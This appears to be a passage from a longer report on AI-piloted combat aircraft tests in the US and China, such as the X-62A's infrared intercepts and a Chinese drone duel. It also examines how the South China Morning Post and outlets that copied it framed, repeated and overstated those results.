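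### The X-62A in 2026

The X-62A's more recent tests address a weakness of many earlier fights, in which the software received its opponent's position without having to detect it. In April 2026, the aircraft carried an infrared search and track pod, a sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat. AI software used the pod's data to intercept real aircraft 27 times over eight flights, D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Ryan (2026) identifies the target as a T-38, a small jet trainer, in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

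An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but not its distance directly, so the software must estimate the range or get it from another source. Flying an intercept on such data is a real advance on fighting a virtual opponent, but it is easier than a dogfight because it ends when the intercepting aircraft reaches a good position. The 27 successes are also hard to judge without the number of failures. Norinco's infrared work had reached only simulated F-15 manoeuvres when SCMP covered it in 2025.

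Only one X-62A exists, which limits how many tests it can fly. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI pilot was flying a standard F-16 modified under a programme called VENOM. The modification doesn't change the jet's core software, and it lets the pilot aboard switch between human and AI control. Several F-16s have received it, and DARPA plans to use them to test AI pilots in fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Such fights depend more on sensors and missiles, and less on getting behind the enemy, than the 2023 dogfights did.

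In October, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) that the US Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for tests on the X-62A in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, though it had planned to select only three. The aircraft, which still carries safety pilots, is getting a better radar, more computing power and room for extra sensors.

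### Has China flown an AI pilot in a full-size fighter?

Engineers at the Chinese Flight Test Establishment in Xian, which tests new Chinese aircraft, helped write the 2025 survey, and they should know the country's public record well. The survey says that most achievements in aviation AI remain at the laboratory stage and have not been fully validated in real flight. It also credits the X-62A with the first complex combat manoeuvring by AI in a full-size fighter. Chinese test engineers have little reason to flatter an American programme, so this admission is more convincing than the survey's figures for the X-62A's reaction time.

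The Chinese projects they describe are at an earlier stage. Shenying-1, from the Academy of Military Sciences, starts with simulated battles of up to 32 aircraft a side and leaves flight tests for later. A J-10 fighter modified to direct its engine thrust has flown extreme manoeuvres, and its control system can imitate the handling of other fighters. The X-62A was built to do something similar, so the J-10 might make a good platform for an AI pilot. According to the survey, it has served the more conventional purpose of supplying data for the J-20's flight controls.

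Research at the Chinese air force's engineering university has also moved to longer ranges. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, trained an AI pilot that controls radar and missiles as well as manoeuvres. It gained 50 points for a kill and lost 50 for being shot down, 20 for a draw and 5 for each missile fired, which penalised both wasting missiles and avoiding the fight. Tested against ten rule-based opponents with different tactics, it won more often and learned faster than standard reinforcement learning. The training and tests were all simulated, with no human opponent.

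None of this work put an AI pilot in a full-size fighter. A secret Chinese test remains possible, and the Americans kept Kendall's flight secret until it was over. But a 2023 journal paper on small drones is not evidence of such a test, and the survey, written two and a half years later, still credited the X-62A with being first.

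## How the stories were framed, repeated and judged

SCMP's infrared story left the limits of the test until after the first few paragraphs, where many readers stop. In the copy that The Star ran, which has eighteen paragraphs, the first describes "a breakthrough set to reshape the future of air combat", and the third gives the researchers' view that even an F-15 could become "virtually defenceless". The story doesn't mention a simulation until the eighth. It says in the sixteenth that the team meant the software as an aid to aiming weapons, and in the last that an enemy could blind the camera with a laser.

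### What comes first and what comes late

Chen's January 2022 story leads with the race against the United States. The claim of learning "5,000 times faster than US counterpart" appears directly under the headline, and the opening sentence repeats the comparison. Readers learn in the fourth paragraph that the fights were simulated, which changes what the claim means. News stories normally start with the biggest claim, which is fine when the later paragraphs only add detail.

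The South China Morning Post's story on the drone duel also mentions the American F-16 near the top, but explains only much further down that the F-16's opponents were not real aircraft. The placement is odd because this limit of the American test makes the Chinese one look better and is the best argument for SCMP's own word "landmark". The limit on the Chinese side, that the AI still depended on simulated training on a large computer on the ground, comes in the final paragraph.

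Chen doesn't always write this way. In his Mach 11 story, he put "simulates" in the headline and "according to computer simulation" just below it. His byline appears on a 2023 SCMP story about a simulated fight against an aircraft like the American B-21 bomber, so the B-21 article in The Star is probably his too. That article opens with the race between China and the United States, but the same sentence refers to the fight as a "virtual duel".

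Most of the boldest predictions in the duel story come from the researchers, and SCMP attributes them. But the team's sentence about an era of AI air combat being "on the horizon" appears under the headline as "AI will soon be the king of the sky". The team didn't write those words, which SCMP put in quotation marks and which are shorter and punchier than the translation in the body of the story.

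The 2024 "black box" story goes further, because the prediction is Chen's own. In a single sentence, he attributes the solution to what "China says" and then calls the work "certain" to change air battles, though its consequences can't be more certain than the result they depend on. To his credit, he puts the American lead in flight testing in the fourth paragraph, where most readers would see it.

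SCMP has covered a similar result more cautiously. When Heron's software beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in 2020, Minnie Chan asked whether this made AI the better pilot and answered within a few paragraphs, "Not so fast, say military analysts." Chan's job was easier because the contest was public and analysts could judge it for themselves, while hardly anyone outside China will have read a Chinese journal paper in the week it appears.

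### How other outlets retold the duel

At least five outlets retold the March 2023 story: Futurism, Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, TweakTown's *AI-powered fighter pilot beats humans in real dogfight for the first time*, EurAsian Times' *Drones Dogfight, As China’s AI-Controlled UAV Outsmarts, Outflanks Human-Operated UAV* and The Defense Post's *China Claims AI-Controlled Drone Outsmarted Human-Operated UAV*. All five reported that both aircraft were drones and that the human was on the ground, though at very different points in their articles. TweakTown and The Defense Post did not mention that the drones were small.

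| Outlet | Where the drones and the ground pilot appear | Names SCMP in the text | Team leader's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism | Middle of the article | Yes | Huang Juntao |
| Flying | Subheading | No | Left out |
| TweakTown | After the claim of victory | Yes | Huang Juntao |
| EurAsian Times | Drones in the headline, ground pilot in the third paragraph | No | Huang Juntao |
| The Defense Post | Opening sentence | No | Huang Juntao |

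The last column suggests that nobody opened the paper. The journal gives the name as Huang Jiangtao, but SCMP spelled it "Juntao." EurAsian Times had printed the correct name a year earlier, in its piece on the 5,000 figure. Flying omits the name but quotes the team in exactly SCMP's English, and two separate translations of the Chinese would be unlikely to match word for word.

TweakTown seems to have worked from Futurism's article. Futurism replaced SCMP's "it" with "the AI" in square brackets in one quotation, and TweakTown has the same brackets. This helps explain how the story grew. SCMP described one human, who failed to shake off the AI before the team stopped the fight at about 90 seconds. Futurism wrote that the AI had "bested humans" and won in "an astonishingly short 90 seconds", though it sensibly added "if confirmed". TweakTown then wrote that the AI was "beating every human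 fighter pilot it encountered".

The other mistakes are smaller. Flying magazine dated the American AI flights to a month before the Chinese paper came out. That was when the Americans announced the flights, which took place in December. Huang's team had said that software, unlike a human pilot, can't lose blood flow to the brain in a hard turn. The Defense Post reported this as a safety benefit for military pilots.

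EurAsian Times added the most. It kept the team's warnings about limited computing power and the cost of a crash, and questioned whether dogfights still matter. It cited a US Air Force study of more than 1,450 air-to-air engagements since 1965, which found that long-range weapons and sensors had made dogfights much rarer. Anil Chopra, a retired Indian air marshal, pointed out that Russia and China are developing low-frequency radars to detect stealth aircraft. If those radars work, they weaken the team's argument that stealth will push air combat back to close range.

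The infrared story changed more as other outlets repeated it. SCMP wrote that the test flights were "mimicking real-world tactics". The military news site SOFX wrote that the team had tested the system "in real-world scenarios", but described the simulations in the next sentence. The Australian air force's learning site lists Mishra's 2025 article for the website Interesting Engineering, *Chinese pilots defeated by AI in high-intensity, unpredictable air combat simulations*. No pilots took part. The learning site offers the article as a way to explore advances in AI for air power, with a note rating Interesting Engineering "High factual reporting".

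### The Associated Press and the missing flight test

In May 2024, Copp wrote for the Associated Press that there was "no indication" China had found a way to test AI pilots outside a simulator. SCMP's duel story and the journal paper were already public.

Copp may have meant only full-size jets, since the previous paragraph opens with the X-62A's operators saying that no other country had an AI jet like theirs. Perhaps neither she nor the people she met at Edwards Air Force Base had come across the Chinese work, or perhaps they knew about it but didn't believe it, since nobody outside the team had confirmed the flight. They may also have been thinking of the whole American cycle of training between simulator and aircraft, which Copp describes just before, and a single drone duel wouldn't show that China had such a cycle. Copp doesn't attribute the sentence to anyone, so it could be an official's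 judgement or her own.

### What the critics found

The most detailed criticism of SCMP's science coverage comes from Zichen Wang, who writes Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. In *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* (2025), he compared nine SCMP stories, none of them about AI dogfighting, with the Chinese papers behind them. He accuses the newspaper of presenting early research as finished weapons, relying on a single paper without outside experts, and bringing up military rivalry that the researchers had not mentioned. Wang says a "tiny group" of reporters wrote most of the stories but declines to name them because he blames the editing.

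SCMP reported in April 2024 that Chinese scientists had increased an F-22's radar signature 60,000 times. The paper behind the story appeared in the same journal as the Mach 11 study. Wang found that SCMP used the term "F-22" 21 times and the researchers never did. They had simulated a network of radars on an ordinary computer. Wang also couldn't find the figure of 60,000 in the paper. SCMP's story says the method increases the F-22's radar signature from one square centimetre to six square metres, or 60,000 square centimetres, so the figure probably comes from dividing the two. Chen's 5,000 figure also came from a division.

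The other story concerned the Jetson TX2i, a chip closely related to the one in CARDC's drone. SCMP wrote that researchers had installed one in a hypersonic aircraft capable of more than Mach 7. According to Pekingnology, the researchers had run a one-dimensional model of an engine on the chip and listed several kinds of further research that a real vehicle would need. SCMP mentioned the need for further research in the story's seventeenth paragraph.

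Wang chose his nine stories to illustrate a problem, so they don't measure how often SCMP gets things wrong. Some of his criticisms apply to the air combat stories, especially the reliance on one paper and the lack of outside experts. The drone duel story is better supported than his examples, because the journal record points to a real flight and CARDC supplied a picture of the fight.

Other writers have found the same faults in other SCMP stories. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that a 2025 headline about a deep-sea cable cutter did not fully match the technical facts. Wang had found that the researchers tested the device in a tank, although SCMP's story emphasised the pressure at 4,000 metres. China in Space's *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?* traced a story about "self-defence bots" for China's space station to a few remarks in a 90-minute public science talk. The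 Indian outlet WION then accused China of violating the Outer Space Treaty.

### Corrections and replies

SCMP has corrected some of its science stories. In January 2024, it reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to Ernie, a chatbot from the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day, a loss of about HK$36 billion. In Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, Wang showed that the researchers had typed a few questions into Ernie and recorded the answers. SCMP then withdrew the claim of a physical link, but still wrote in its correction that the laboratory had "tested its system" on Ernie, though Wang's main point was that no such system existed. Later that year, SCMP also rewrote a headline that had credited Huawei with a widely used method of encoding data.

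The South China Morning Post promises in *Reporting errors* to show every correction in the body of the article. The circulating copies of its air combat stories show no corrections, and they still report that Heron beat several pilots and that the drone duel was a simulation. Some of these are reposts or partial copies, so they could be missing a later correction.

Chen doesn't seem to have answered Wang publicly. His nearest thing to a reply dates from 2018, when he reported that a company in Xian had built a "laser AK-47" able to set fire to targets hundreds of metres away. The National Interest's *Is China's New "Laser Rifle" Actually a Joke?* named Chen and noted that his report gave no power output. A critic quoted in the NZ Herald argued that no battery a person could carry would produce that much heat even at point-blank range, let alone at 800 metres, and hoped for a demonstration.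 Within days, Chen reported in *‘Laser AK-47’?* that the company had released videos of a rooftop test. He deserves credit for returning to the subject so quickly, but the videos also came from the manufacturer, and an independent measurement of the beam's power would have been far more useful.

### Why China lets researchers publish such work

*The Humble Brag* (2025), a commentary by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal for the London defence think tank RUSI, discusses an SCMP story about a simulated battle in which an attack by ten American anti-ship missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. Black and Kaushal presume that the researchers, who work for a state defence company, spoke to SCMP with "state encouragement or at a minimum approval", and ask what China gained from the story.

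Black and Kaushal suggest several possible reasons for publication. Before it sank, the destroyer had jammed the missiles' radar receivers, which are hard to locate because they only listen for signals. The story thus hinted that China could track a stealthy missile very precisely. Publication might also have been meant to unsettle the American missile programme, to advertise the institute's electronic warfare work inside China, or to show that the Chinese military doesn't rig its war games. Black and Kaushal recognise a problem with the first two explanations, since a military that had really learned an enemy missile's secrets would have good reason to keep quiet. In the Maxwell School's *McFate Speaks With Fox News About Secret Chinese Lab* (2024), Sean McFate, who teaches at Syracuse University, says of another simulated attack, this one on American ships, that China may have wanted to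 "simply freak out the American people and the U.S. Navy".

These theories fit the air combat stories less well. RUSI's argument is based on researchers choosing to speak to an English-language newspaper, but SCMP quoted the CARDC team from its paper and mentioned no interview. Somebody presumably cleared that paper for publication, but in a Chinese-language journal read mostly by Chinese engineers. The cable cutter story gives another reason for caution, because its paper had been in a subscription database for about a month before SCMP wrote about it, and a Lowy scholar then read the "very public unveiling" as a strategic message. If the CARDC team was advertising to anyone, the most likely customer was its own military, since the team said it had designed the AI pilot to be easy for the armed forces to use.

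### The case for the stories

No China specialist appears to have published a defence of Chen by name, but a good one can be made. Few people outside China read *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, so without SCMP most English readers would never have heard of the drone duel. Even a well-placed reporter can easily leave such work out, as Copp did in the sentence about China. Wang himself calls SCMP the "most essential global source for news on China today".

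The stories can also be checked, because they usually name the journal, the institute and the lead researcher. Wang used these details to find the papers he cited against the newspaper. A reporter inventing claims would be unlikely to include details that make them easy to check.

The papers behind the stories are harder to find than they should be. Pekingnology notes that SCMP doesn't link to outside sources, and that many of the papers are in a subscription database that readers have to search in Chinese. A reader looking for the drone duel paper would also start with a misspelt name and a publication date that doesn't match the journal's. A link to the journal's page would have solved both problems.
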